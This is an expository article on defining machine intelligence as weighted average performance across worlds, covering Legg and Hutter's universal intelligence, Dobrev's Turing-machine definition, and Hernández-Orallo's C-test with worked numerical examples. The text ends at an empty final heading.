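# Intelligence as average performance across many interactive worlds: the definitions of Dobrev, Legg and Hutter

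## Agents, worlds and weighted averages

Some theorists of artificial intelligence define intelligence as average performance. An agent (a program, an animal, a person) receives a score in each of a large collection of worlds. Its intelligence is the average of these scores, with some worlds counting more than others. Definitions of this kind ignore how the agent works internally. They also don't list abilities such as memory, planning or language, on the assumption that an agent without them would score badly in some worlds.

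The idea took formal shape in two places at about the same time. Dimiter Dobrev, of the Institute of Mathematics and Informatics in Sofia, published a popular version in a Bulgarian computer magazine in November 2000. Dobrev (2004), in *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, defined AI as a program that "in an arbitrary world will cope not worse than a human". The comparison with a human made this definition informal. Dobrev (2005), in *Formal Definition of AI*, replaced it with a requirement that the program's average success over a finite set of worlds be above 70 percent.

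Also in 2000, Marcus Hutter wrote *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It describes an agent, later named AIXI, that would collect as much reward as possible in a world it does not know beforehand, and it includes an ordering of agents by intelligence. Hutter published a book on the subject in 2005. He and Shane Legg, a colleague at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, turned the ordering into a numerical measure, which they presented in a short conference poster in 2005, a technical report in 2006 and a full-length paper in 2007. That paper, *Universal Intelligence*, starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats their measure as the prototype of a class of weighted intelligence measures.

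### The loop of action, observation and reward

Dobrev's and Hutter's definitions rest on much the same set-up, familiar from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each time step the world, also called the environment, sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The world takes the action and returns the next observation and reward. In Legg and Hutter's version, actions and observations come from finite lists and the reward is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can. What earns the reward differs from world to world, and the agent has to find that out for itself, much as a dog learns a trick from treats rather than from an explanation.

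Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is either one dollar or zero. Fair coins show one head half of the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. An agent that always guesses one head therefore wins half of the rounds, and no strategy does better.

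Suppose instead that each coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Two heads now come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in only 32 percent. The agent that always guesses one head wins less than a third of the time. An agent that keeps count of past tosses will notice the bias after a while, switch to guessing two, and win twice as often. (The switch pays as soon as the chance of heads exceeds two thirds.)

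The interaction history records the first observation, reward and action, then the second observation, reward and action, and so on up to the present. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. Legg and Hutter write π for the policy, so π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the second action is a₂, given the history so far. They write μ for the world, which is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every history that ends in an action.

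The policy must depend on the whole history because the agent could not learn otherwise. If it could respond only to the latest observation, it could not count heads as the player does. Legg and Hutter describe a simpler world with two actions, up and down, where the observation is always blank and the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The perfect strategy is to alternate, but a policy that saw only the blank observation could do no better than choose at random and change direction half of the time. A policy that takes the full history as input can express any method of learning, good or bad.

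This description leaves out the inner workings of the world. Dobrev gives each world a set of internal states, most of which the agent may never see. But he also notes that if two worlds would return the same observations for every possible sequence of actions, no experiment could tell the agent which one it was in. The world's responses are enough to score the agent. Even so, in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, Dobrev (2013) objects to leaving out the internal states of either the world or the agent.

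In the Two Coins Game, a guess affects only the reward, not later tosses, which makes the world passive in Hutter's terminology. Predicting the next item in a sequence is also passive. Chess is active because each move changes the positions the player faces later. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, criticise earlier tests for using only passive worlds and so never measuring whether an agent can allow for the later consequences of its actions.

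### Value and the weighted average

The value of an agent in one world is its expected total reward there, averaged over any chance in the agent's behavior or the world's. Over ten rounds with fair coins, for example, the agent that always guesses one head has a value of five dollars. It is hard to decide how many steps to count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with another that spends its first 80 steps experimenting, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent catches up at step 640, and by step 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

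Which agent is better depends on how much late rewards count, so every definition in this family must account for the timing of rewards. In Dobrev's formal definition, a life lasts 100 games and the score is the average result. Legg and Hutter allow only worlds in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Both methods give the agent a score between 0 and 1 for each world.

To combine these numbers, one gives every world a weight, multiplies the agent's value in each world by that weight, and adds up the products. The set of weights is the environment distribution. For example, suppose there are two agents and three worlds, A, B and C, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. One agent is a specialist that is perfect in C and nearly useless elsewhere, and the other is a generalist.

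| | World A | World B | World C | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | | |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.425 |

Both agents have a plain average of 0.4. With the weights, the specialist gets 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2 and the generalist gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.425. Exchanging the weights of A and C raises the specialist's sum to 0.5375 and lowers the generalist's to 0.275, which reverses the ranking although neither agent has changed. In general, the specialist scores higher whenever 0.8 times the weight of C is greater than 0.5 times the weight of A plus 0.3 times the weight of B.

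The weights determine which agent counts as more intelligent, unless one agent does at least as well as the other in every world. In that case, it can't score lower under any weights. Such cases are rare among agents with different strengths, and most of the argument over these definitions is about where the weights should come from.

### Where the weights come from

Equal weights, which seem the fairest choice, work for three worlds but not for infinitely many. The weights would add up to infinity if every world had the same positive weight, however small, and to zero if every world had weight zero. Dobrev makes this point, as do Legg and Hutter.

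If the length of a life is limited, there are only finitely many distinguishable worlds, and they could all be given equal weight. Dobrev rejects equal weighting because every continuation of a history is equally common among all possible worlds of a given length. For example, if the worlds produce a row of zeros and ones for the agent to predict, exactly as many continue 01010101 with 1 as with 0, so any prediction is right in half of them. An agent that learns from experience therefore scores no better than one that guesses.

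Some worlds must therefore count for more, and Dobrev, Legg and Hutter all give more weight to simple ones. They cite Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter give the example of a standard intelligence test question that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everybody answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. Examiners who mark 10 as right and 58 as wrong are assuming that the simpler rule is likelier, and an average that gives simple worlds more weight rests on the same assumption.

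Applying it requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) describes it as roughly the object's compressed size. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. An irregular row of zeros and ones of the same length has no such short program, and most rows are irregular. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−2) programs shorter than n − 2 bits, so at least three quarters of the strings cannot be shortened by more than two bits.

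The program for a world computes the probabilities of the next observation and reward, so the outcomes may be random. The Two Coins Game is a simple world in this sense, even though a long record of its tosses would almost certainly be incompressible.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition also has to fix a reference machine, a universal computer used to measure program length. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, concede that this change can still reorder the agents. A world of complexity K gets the weight 2^−K, so each additional bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum over all computable worlds of 2^−K times the agent's value in each.

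These weights add up to infinity if any string of bits may serve as a program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^−n, so the strings of each length contribute a total of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. The sum is finite if programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) gives an easy way to ensure this, which is to end every program with the command END and allow that command nowhere else.

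The weights 2^−length of prefix-free programs add up to at most 1, a result called the Kraft inequality. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves it by giving each program the stretch of numbers from 0 to 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that program. A program of n bits gets a stretch of length 2^−n. Two stretches could overlap only if one program were the beginning of the other, which the prefix-free rule forbids. The stretches therefore lie side by side on a line of length 1, so their lengths add up to at most 1.

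The weights in the example above fit this scheme. If the shortest programs for worlds A, B and C are 0, 10 and 110, their lengths are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which gives the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their stretches of the line run from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 3/4, and from 3/4 to 7/8. The last eighth is free for all other worlds, whose programs must begin with 111. Infinitely many worlds fit there, for instance those with programs 1110, 11110, 111110 and so on, whose weights are 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on. These weights are all different and add up to exactly 1/8.

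The drawback of using K is that no program can compute it for every string. Bédard's proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. One could then write a second program that uses the first to compute the complexity of every string in order, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Suppose that the program for K and the instructions for the search take up ten thousand bits. Writing down the number one million takes about 41 more. The second program is then about 10,041 bits long, but it prints a string chosen because no program of a million bits or fewer can print it. If the program for K were longer, a number larger than a million would produce the same contradiction.

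One can approximate K from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one so far that has printed the string. But there is no general way to know when the search has reached the true minimum. Computing an agent's score therefore requires replacing K with something computable or using a finite set of worlds, as Dobrev did.

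## The C-test: predicting sequences of known complexity

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and N. Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998, before Dobrev and Hutter published their definitions. It is an intelligence test that uses a computable measure of complexity in place of K. The examinee sees the first letters of a series and has to supply the next one, as in many IQ tests. The C stands for comprehension, which *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes as finding the predominant pattern in the evidence.

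Some psychologists regard intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. On that view, the hardest questions are the most complex ones, so a formal measure of complexity would provide a formal test of intelligence. Legg and Hutter think the mathematician Gregory Chaitin was perhaps the first to suggest this. The makers of an ordinary IQ test measure a question's difficulty by trying it on people and counting the wrong answers, whereas the C-test's makers calculate the difficulty of a series without testing it on anyone.

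Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives three examples:

| Complexity | Series |
|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ... |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... |

The first series moves forward three letters at a time, so the next letter is m. The second interleaves two series. The letters in odd positions run backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and those in even positions move forward by two (a, c, e), so g comes next. In the third, every letter from the seventh on is one later in the alphabet than the letter four places before it, which gives d. The opening letters don't fit this rule, but they would if a second b followed the first, so the printed version may be missing a letter. The answer would still be d with that letter restored.

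### Levin's Kt

The numbers in the first column are values of Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed. K counts only the length of a program. Kt also counts its running time:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of length(p) + log₂ time(p)

Length is measured in bits and time in steps on the reference machine, so a faster computer doesn't change the result. Doubling the running time adds as much to the score as one extra bit of program. For example, a 20-bit program that prints a string in 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that prints the same string in 16 steps scores 25 + 4 = 29. The second program is better by this measure, although the first is better by K because it is shorter.

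The time term makes Kt computable. A program that contains the string and prints it gives a first score, h. A program of l bits can match or beat that score only if it finishes within 2^(h−l) steps, so one can find Kt by running every program of up to h bits for its allotted time. The same search can't compute K, because without a time limit, a short program that is still running might yet print the string.

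The search still takes a lot of computation. There are 2^l programs of l bits, and each may need 2^(h−l) steps, so each length takes up to 2^h steps and all lengths together take up to about h × 2^h. That is 21 million steps for h = 20 and 44 trillion for h = 40. An examiner can grade short series with simple rules this way, but each added unit of complexity slightly more than doubles the work.

Like K, Kt depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine changes Kt by at most a constant only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. If one machine needs eight times as many steps to simulate another, the logarithm in Kt grows by 3, whatever the program. If it needed the square of the number of steps, the logarithm would double, and the difference between the two values of Kt would have no upper limit.

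### Which continuation is right

Any continuation of a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8 fits some rule. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, provides a principled way to choose among continuations. Solomonoff induction considers every program that would print the series so far, gives each a weight of 2^−length, and adds up the weights of the programs that agree on the next term.

Suppose only two programs fit the sequence a, d, g, j. The first has 10 bits and moves forward three letters at each step, so its next letter is m. The second has 14 bits and repeats the four letters, so its next letter is a. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1, which gives m a probability of 94 percent. If the second program were only one bit longer than the first, m would have a probability of two thirds.

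A predictor that always picks the letter with the most weight makes a limited number of mistakes on any series that a program can generate. After a mistake, the only programs left are those that predicted the true letter. They had no more weight than the programs that predicted the chosen letter, so each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, by the Kraft inequality, and can't fall below the weight of the program that generates the series. If that program has 100 bits, its weight is 2^−100, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the series runs. No program can carry out this procedure in full, for the same reason that none can compute K.

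According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the C-test uses only series in which one pattern explains every letter without exceptions and is much simpler than any other pattern that does so. The letters a and d alone are not enough, because they fit both "move forward three letters" and "alternate between a and d", which are about equally simple.

A change of reference machine is also less likely to reverse a wide gap. If the change can alter each complexity by at most 2, two complexities more than 4 apart stay in the same order. But this guarantee is weak for short series. The limit on the change depends on the length of the program that lets one machine imitate another. That program could easily be longer than 14 bits, which would put the limit above every complexity in the table above. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that their selection rule reduces the subjectivity of the test without removing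 it.

### The score and the trial on people

To score the test, Hernández-Orallo takes the share of correct answers at each level of complexity h, multiplies it by h^e, and adds up the levels. The exponent e is the examiner's choice. With e = 0 every level counts equally, and with e = 1 a level counts in proportion to its complexity. The choice can decide who does better, as in this invented example:

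| | Level 8 | Level 10 | Level 12 | Score, e = 0 | Score, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First examinee | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Second examinee | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 10.4 |

Both settings differ from the 2^−K weights of universal intelligence, under which complex levels must eventually count for less. Hernández-Orallo (2014) shows in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that how quickly the weight falls depends on how programs mark their end. If there is only one program of each length, the weight of a level halves with each additional bit. Suppose instead that programs consist of four-bit words and that one of the sixteen possible words marks the end. Each additional word then multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16, so the level's total weight falls by only a sixteenth. The weight still falls, and Hernández-Orallo objects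 that most examiners would want hard problems to count for at least as much as easy ones.

In the trial on people, the share of correct answers fell as complexity rose. The same people took a conventional IQ test, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report a high correlation between the two sets of results. The first finding is more informative, because a formula that contained no data about people predicted which series they would find difficult. In an ordinary test, questions are classed as hard because many people get them wrong, so harder questions always have fewer correct answers. The correlation with IQ is less surprising, since IQ tests contain very similar questions.

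Hernández-Orallo calls these results preliminary. He also remarks that success seemed to be very low from complexity 8 upward. This is odd if a, d, g, j, which has complexity 9, is a typical item, because most adults would probably get it right.

Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the test to machines too, but in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a specialized program could do reasonably well on typical IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that the program exploited the fact that most questions come in a few formats. In one of these, which the C-test also uses, the test-taker fills in a missing letter or number in the middle or at the end of a series. We can reasonably expect a person who continues letter series well to be able to do other things. Legg and Hutter point out that this expectation fails for a program that contains only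 methods for answering common test questions.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measures perhaps only a part of intelligence. They also gave the counterargument that finding a pattern requires other abilities too, such as memory to store and compare observations and deduction to check a hypothesis against them. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, still uses this approach. It proposes a test of current AI models that relies on prediction, compression and problems of increasing complexity rather than on questions designed around people.

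### What a series can't test

A series can become a world of the kind described earlier, with observations, actions and rewards. At each step the world shows a letter, the agent guesses the next one, and the world then shows that letter and pays 1 for a correct guess. With a, d, g, j, a run might go like this:

| Step | Reward for the last guess | Letter shown | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a | b |
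| 2 | 0 | d | g |
| 3 | 1 | g | j |
| 4 | 1 | j | m |
| 5 | 1 | m | p |

This agent earns 3 out of 4 by the fifth step. The C-test would record only the guess at step 4, since the examinee can't guess until several letters have appeared. But Hernández-Orallo suggested in 2000 that examinees who can't understand instructions should receive the correct answer, or a reward or penalty, after each guess.

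The world in the table is passive because the letters appear in the same order whatever the agent guesses. Passive worlds don't have to be series. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana if it presses the matching one of three buttons. The ball then appears in a random cell, whichever button the chimpanzee pressed. The chimpanzee has to try some buttons to discover the rule, so a little exploration helps. Exploration is useless in a letter series, because the next letter always shows which guess would have been right.

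Planning doesn't help there either, because each guess affects only one reward, so the best strategy is to make the most likely guess every time. Suppose instead that the letters are random and that the agent has a button which uses up one round but makes every later letter visible in advance. Over ten rounds, an agent that only guesses can expect 10/26, or about 0.4, correct answers. An agent that presses the button in the first round gets 9. To do so, it has to give up an immediate chance of reward for later ones, and no series of letters can test whether an agent would do that.

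Legg and Hutter arranged the ideal agents and the tests in a two-by-two scheme:

| | Ideal agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive worlds | Solomonoff induction | C-test |
| Active worlds | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

AIXI adds a choice of actions to Solomonoff's prediction method, and universal intelligence similarly extends the C-test from series to interactive worlds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that universal intelligence is a definition and not yet a test that anyone could give. Their version of the table has separate columns for definitions and tests, with a question mark where the test for interactive worlds should be. They propose such a test in the same paper.

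Hernández-Orallo also disputes that universal intelligence is the right extension of the C-test. In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is also the pattern that the examinee has to find, so the problem and its solution have the same complexity. In an active world, the two complexities can be very different. A world might show an elaborate film and reward the agent whenever it presses the left button. The program is long, but the solution is trivial. Universal intelligence weights worlds by the complexity of the problem, whereas Hernández-Orallo holds that the C-test items were hard because of the complexity of their solutions.

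He therefore proposes to measure a world's difficulty by the length of the shortest policy that earns an acceptable score in it, for instance 0.9 out of 1. A policy of 80 bits can't succeed in a world of difficulty above 80, because its success would make the difficulty at most 80. Every agent therefore stops succeeding above some level, so an examiner can give all levels equal weight and still get a finite total. This no longer holds if difficulty includes running time, as in Kt. A very short policy might then succeed in very difficult worlds by running for an enormous number of steps, so the examiner would have to limit the steps or give the higher levels less weight.

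## Dobrev's definition: average success over worlds made by small Turing machines

Dobrev's first definition required only that a program cope in an arbitrary world no worse than a human. It had no measure of complexity and no formula for a score. *AI*, Dobrev's magazine article of November 2000, describes an intellect as a thing that knows nothing but can learn, so a newborn baby counts as one. The baby would fail Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human in conversation. Dobrev objects that Turing's test measures education as well as intellect, and compares this to defining a computer by the games that come with it.

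The agent aims for many victories and few losses, which it recognizes by two special signals. To test whether a program is AI, an examiner writes several artificial worlds and lets the program learn in each for a while. The examiner then checks the program's results against a standard, such as nine victories for every loss over the next hundred steps. The worlds must not be too complicated for a human. They must also not allow fatal errors, from which the agent can never recover, because a program could make one before it has had time to learn.

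### A world behind five lamps

A world in these definitions consists of a set of internal states, a starting state s₀ and two functions. World(s, d) gives the next state when the agent takes action d in state s. View(s) gives what the agent observes in state s, which may be only a small part of the state.

In *AI in arbitrary world*, Dobrev (2005) illustrates this with a game of tic-tac-toe that the player sees only through a panel of lamps. The internal state includes the whole board and the position of an "eye" that rests on one of the nine cells. Two lamps show whether that cell holds a cross, a nought or nothing. Three others flash for a victory, a loss and a bad move. The player sets three checkboxes, which gives eight possible commands. Four of them move the eye, one puts a cross in the cell under it, one starts a new game after the old one has ended, and the remaining two are always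 bad moves. After the player places a cross, World adds the opponent's nought in a random free cell. View hides every cell except the one under the eye.

A player who has never heard of tic-tac-toe has to discover that there is a board. The player can learn from the lamps, for example, that "left" never works more than twice in a row, and that a cell usually looks the same when the eye returns to it. Dobrev gave this world to students for 45 minutes, and all of them failed.

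### Why the human had to go

The trial shows that human performance is an awkward standard. Dobrev considered the result unreliable, because the panel made a simple game needlessly obscure and practised students would have done much better. A program that fails in this world does no worse than the students did that day, but it might do much worse than the same students after a month of practice.

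Readers noticed the problem within weeks. In the newsgroup exchange *Discussion in comp.ai.games* (Fiesch, gordon and Virgil, 2000), gordon asked which human Dobrev meant. Virgil pointed out that any two ordinary people, say Fred and Bruce, will each do better than the other in some worlds. If Fred is the standard, Bruce isn't intelligent, and a program that passed would have to be superhuman. Virgil proposed instead that the program should have to do at least as well as 50 percent of humans. This settles which human is meant, but an examiner would have to test a sample of people in every world.

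In 2013 Dobrev described another difficulty with the first definition. It gives the program an endless life so that it has plenty of time to learn, but people die. A finite stretch of time doesn't affect an average over an endless one, so even a program that plays at random would eventually do no worse than a dead human. Dobrev therefore had to compare the program with an abstract human being who never gets tired, bored or ill, and whom nobody can test.

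Dobrev also argues that a program could satisfy the first definition even if some world rewards humans and penalizes robots. Such a world can distinguish them only by their actions, so the program could learn to act like a human and would then receive the same rewards. This is close to Turing's test, except that the program may fail at first. The rule against fatal errors matters here because without it the world could penalize the program forever for its first clumsy attempts.

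In 2004 the logician Dimiter Skordev told Dobrev that the definition was not formal at all and that it was unclear how to make it formal. Dobrev responded with his 2005 definition.

### Games and Success

The 2005 definition keeps World and View and divides the agent's life into games. Each game lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends with a signal of victory, loss or draw. In the first version, the world behaves after each game as it did at the start, so a lost game has no effect on the next one and no error can be fatal.

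Dobrev first considered scoring a life by victories minus losses, but in an endless life this difference could grow without limit. The score is instead

Success = (2 × victories + draws) / (2 × games)

which always lies between 0 and 1. An agent with 60 wins, 20 draws and 20 losses gets (120 + 20) / 200 = 0.70. The final definition requires more than 0.70, so this agent just fails. With one more win and one draw fewer it would get 141 / 200 = 0.705 and pass.

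For an endless life, Success is the value that the score approaches as the number of games grows. But the score may never settle. If an agent wins one game, loses the next two, wins the next four, loses the next eight, and so on, its score will swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. In such cases, Dobrev defines Success as the midpoint of the two extremes, which is 1/2 here.

### Programs that pass too easily

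Dobrev then looked for programs that satisfied the definition without seeming intelligent, and changed the definition when he found one. The paper calls these programs "trivial decisions" (TD1 to TD6), though "trivial solutions" is the more usual English term.

At this stage the worlds involve no chance, so the same actions always produce the same game. TD1 plays at random until it wins and then repeats the winning moves forever. It needs to remember only the last game. In an endless life, its score approaches 1 in every world where victory is possible, however long the first win takes.

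If victory is impossible, TD1 keeps playing at random and may miss a draw. TD2 corrects this by trying every possible strategy in turn. It repeats the first one that wins or, if none wins, one that draws. The list of strategies is finite because games have a maximum length. With two possible actions, a game of ten steps has 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of moves. A game of 1,000 steps has 2^1,000, a number of 302 digits, but TD2 can still try them all because its life is endless.

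TD2 does as well as any agent can in every such world, so it copes no worse than a human. Dobrev found it suspicious that such a simple program could satisfy the definition, and concluded that worlds without chance were too restrictive. He then allowed World to select the next state at random from several possibilities, each with its own probability. The agent's next observation must reveal which state World selected. Repeating the moves from a lucky win is no longer enough, because they may lose the next time.

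### The Max-Sum algorithm

The Max-Sum algorithm finds the best strategy in a game of chance by working backwards through a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with the world's random responses. The end of a game is worth 1 for a victory, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Where the agent chooses, the position is worth as much as the best option (the Max). Where the world responds at random, the position is worth the sum of the values of the possible next positions, each multiplied by its probability (the Sum).

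In Dobrev's example, a person leaving for work can walk either to the car or straight to the bus stop. Suppose that driving gets the commuter there on time, which is a victory, and that the early bus is a little late, which is a draw. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that someone has stolen the car with probability 0.01. The commuter can then wait for a late bus, which means a loss, or call a taxi, which arrives on time with probability 0.4 and otherwise also means a loss.

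The taxi is worth 0.4 and the late bus 0, so finding the car gone is worth 0.4. Walking to the car is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.994, and the early bus is worth 0.5. Max-Sum therefore chooses the car.

Min-Max, the method used in chess programs, assumes the worst outcome at every point where Max-Sum takes an average. An agent using it would assume that the car had been stolen and the taxi would be late, value the walk to the car at 0, and take the bus every morning. Assuming the worst makes sense against an opponent who is trying to win, but Dobrev's worlds have no aims, so there is no reason to expect the worst from them.

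Max-Sum needs the probabilities, which the agent doesn't have at the start. TD3 would play at random until it had enough statistics to estimate the whole tree, then switch to Max-Sum, but no such program can exist because the statistics are never certain to be sufficient. TD4 instead collects statistics while playing by Max-Sum, occasionally experimenting with a move that differs from Max-Sum's. If it experiments in 2 percent of games, the experiments can lower its long-run score by at most 0.02. Dobrev calls this permitted loss the program's courage and notes that, surprisingly, the less courage a program has, the closer it comes to perfection. This holds only in an endless life, where even very rare experiments eventually produce good statistics.

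### A life of 100 games

TD2 and TD4 succeed because time spent learning does not count against them in an endless life. Dobrev asks how long someone who plays chess at random would have to wait for an accidental win. A robot that needed a thousand years to learn to sweep a floor would satisfy the definition but be useless.

Dobrev therefore limited life to 100 games and made Success the score over all of them. There is no separate training period, so early mistakes count in full. With at most 1,000 steps per game, a life can last up to 100,000 steps. (The paper gives 10,000, which must be a slip.)

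The limit changes the simple programs' scores. Suppose a world has no randomness and no drawn games, and random play wins one game in 20. TD1 then loses about 19 games before its first win and scores about 0.81 over its whole life. If random play wins only one game in 1,000, TD1 has a 90 percent chance of never winning.

A short life also blurs the difference between ordinary and fatal errors. By one of the two definitions Dobrev gave in 2013, a fatal error is a step that lowers the highest success the agent can still expect. No single loss lowers it in an endless series of independent games, but in a life of 100 games every avoidable loss does, though only by 0.01. Dobrev therefore dropped the requirement that worlds contain no fatal errors.

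The number 100 is a choice, and a different number could change how the programs rank. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2024), a summary of a doctoral thesis, leaves out this version of the definition, partly because it fixes the length of life.

### Worlds from small Turing machines

The definition also has to limit the complexity of the worlds and give simple ones more weight. Dobrev did both with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table determines what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol under its head.

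Each time the machine returns to its starting state, one step of the agent's life ends. The agent observes the symbol the machine has just written, and the agent's action replaces the symbol now under the head. Some machines would run forever without returning to the starting state, and no general method can identify them in advance. The examiner interrupts any machine that takes more than 800 of its own steps without an output, and records a draw. A game also ends in a draw after 1,000 observations without a result.

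A machine's size is its number of states plus the number of extra random options in its table. Dobrev includes all machines of size up to 20 and weights them equally. He later called an agent's average Success over these machines its IQ.

The tape keeps its contents from one game to the next. This connects the games, as Dobrev wanted, but it also makes fatal errors possible again. For example, one loss might leave a mark on the tape that makes every later game a loss too. Changes to the tape are also a problem for TD1, because repeating its winning moves may then give a different result.

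### Why equal weights favour simple worlds

Giving every machine equal weight does not give every world equal weight, because many machines can produce the same world. The smallest alphabet the definition allows has five symbols. With that alphabet, a machine with 20 states has a table of 20 × 5 = 100 entries. Each entry combines one of 20 next states, one of 5 symbols and one of 2 directions, so it has 200 possibilities. There are 200^100 such deterministic machines, or about 10^230.

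Suppose that a machine never enters one of its states. The five entries for that state have no effect, and one can fill them in 200^5 ways, or 320 billion, without changing the world. Every further unused state multiplies the number of copies by another 320 billion:

| States in use | Unused states | Ways to fill the unused states |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 1 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| 15 | 5 | 3.4 × 10^57 |
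| 10 | 10 | 1.1 × 10^115 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.8 × 10^172 |

A world that needs only 5 states thus counts enormously more than one that needs all 20. Even the most complex worlds can have about 10^17 machines of size 20, because renaming the 19 states other than the starting state gives another machine for the same world. Dobrev writes that these worlds have no second machine of that size, which isn't quite right, but 10^17 is tiny beside the numbers lower in the table. Dobrev uses the same argument in a 2009 lecture, *One talk about the Artificial Intelligence*: if all programs have equal weight, simpler models are more probable because more programs compute them.

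The argument compares one simple world with one complex world. Simple worlds may still make up little of the average, because there are so many more complex ones. A table keeps its machine within five particular states only if all 25 entries for those states lead back to one of the five. In a randomly filled table, each entry does so with probability 1/4, and all 25 do so with probability 1/4^25. The four states that join the starting state can be chosen in 3,876 ways, so fewer than 4 machines in a trillion have such a table. Machines without such a table can still behave simply, because many entries are never used, but Dobrev does not estimate how many of these machines do.

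A similar count shows that an examiner who drew worlds at random would hardly ever get one with chance in it. A random option takes up one unit of size, so a machine with one such option can have only 19 states. Dobrev remarks that there are many times fewer of these machines but does not give the ratio. With five symbols, there are about two trillion machines without chance for each machine with one random option, and machines with more random options are rarer still. Dobrev had introduced chance because TD2 was perfect without it, but in the final version the main obstacle to TD2 is the short life.

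### The threshold of 0.7

Because there are finitely many worlds and each life has finite length, there must be a best strategy. TD5 finds it by brute force. It computes the average Success of every possible strategy for 100 games over all the worlds, then plays the best one. This program would be easy to write, but it would not make its first move before the end of the universe.

Dobrev considered defining AI as any program that scores within 0.1 of TD5. But nobody can calculate TD5's score, so nobody could have checked whether a program met this condition. The final definition instead calls a program AI if its average Success over the selected worlds is more than 0.7. Dobrev assumed without proof that TD5 scores about 0.8. If it scores less than 0.7, no program satisfies the definition, and the threshold would have to be lower.

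At the lower end of the scale, Dobrev gives a score of 1/2 to a program that ignores its observations, whether it moves at random or always makes the same move. Every machine has a twin with the symbols for victory and loss exchanged throughout its table. A program that ignores its observations makes the same moves in both, so its two scores average 1/2. A program can score below 1/2 only if it uses its observations badly or is designed to lose.

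One can also calculate an upper limit on average success for machines with 20 states and five symbols. A table entry signals a victory if it leads back to the starting state (1 chance in 20) and writes the victory symbol (1 chance in 5). Each entry in a random table therefore has a 1 percent chance of signaling a victory, and the chance that none of the 100 entries does so is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. In worlds without such an entry, the agent can at best draw every game. An agent that did this and won every game in all the other worlds would average 0.37 × 0.5 + 0.63 × 1, or about 0.82.

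To score 0.8, TD5 would need an average of 0.97 in the worlds whose tables do contain a victory. In some of these worlds the agent can never reach the victory entry, and in others it would learn too late how to reach it. Dobrev's figure is therefore barely possible but looks too high. Even a score of 0.7 would require an average of 0.82 in those worlds. It is an open question whether any program can satisfy the definition.

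### Sampling and the cramming program

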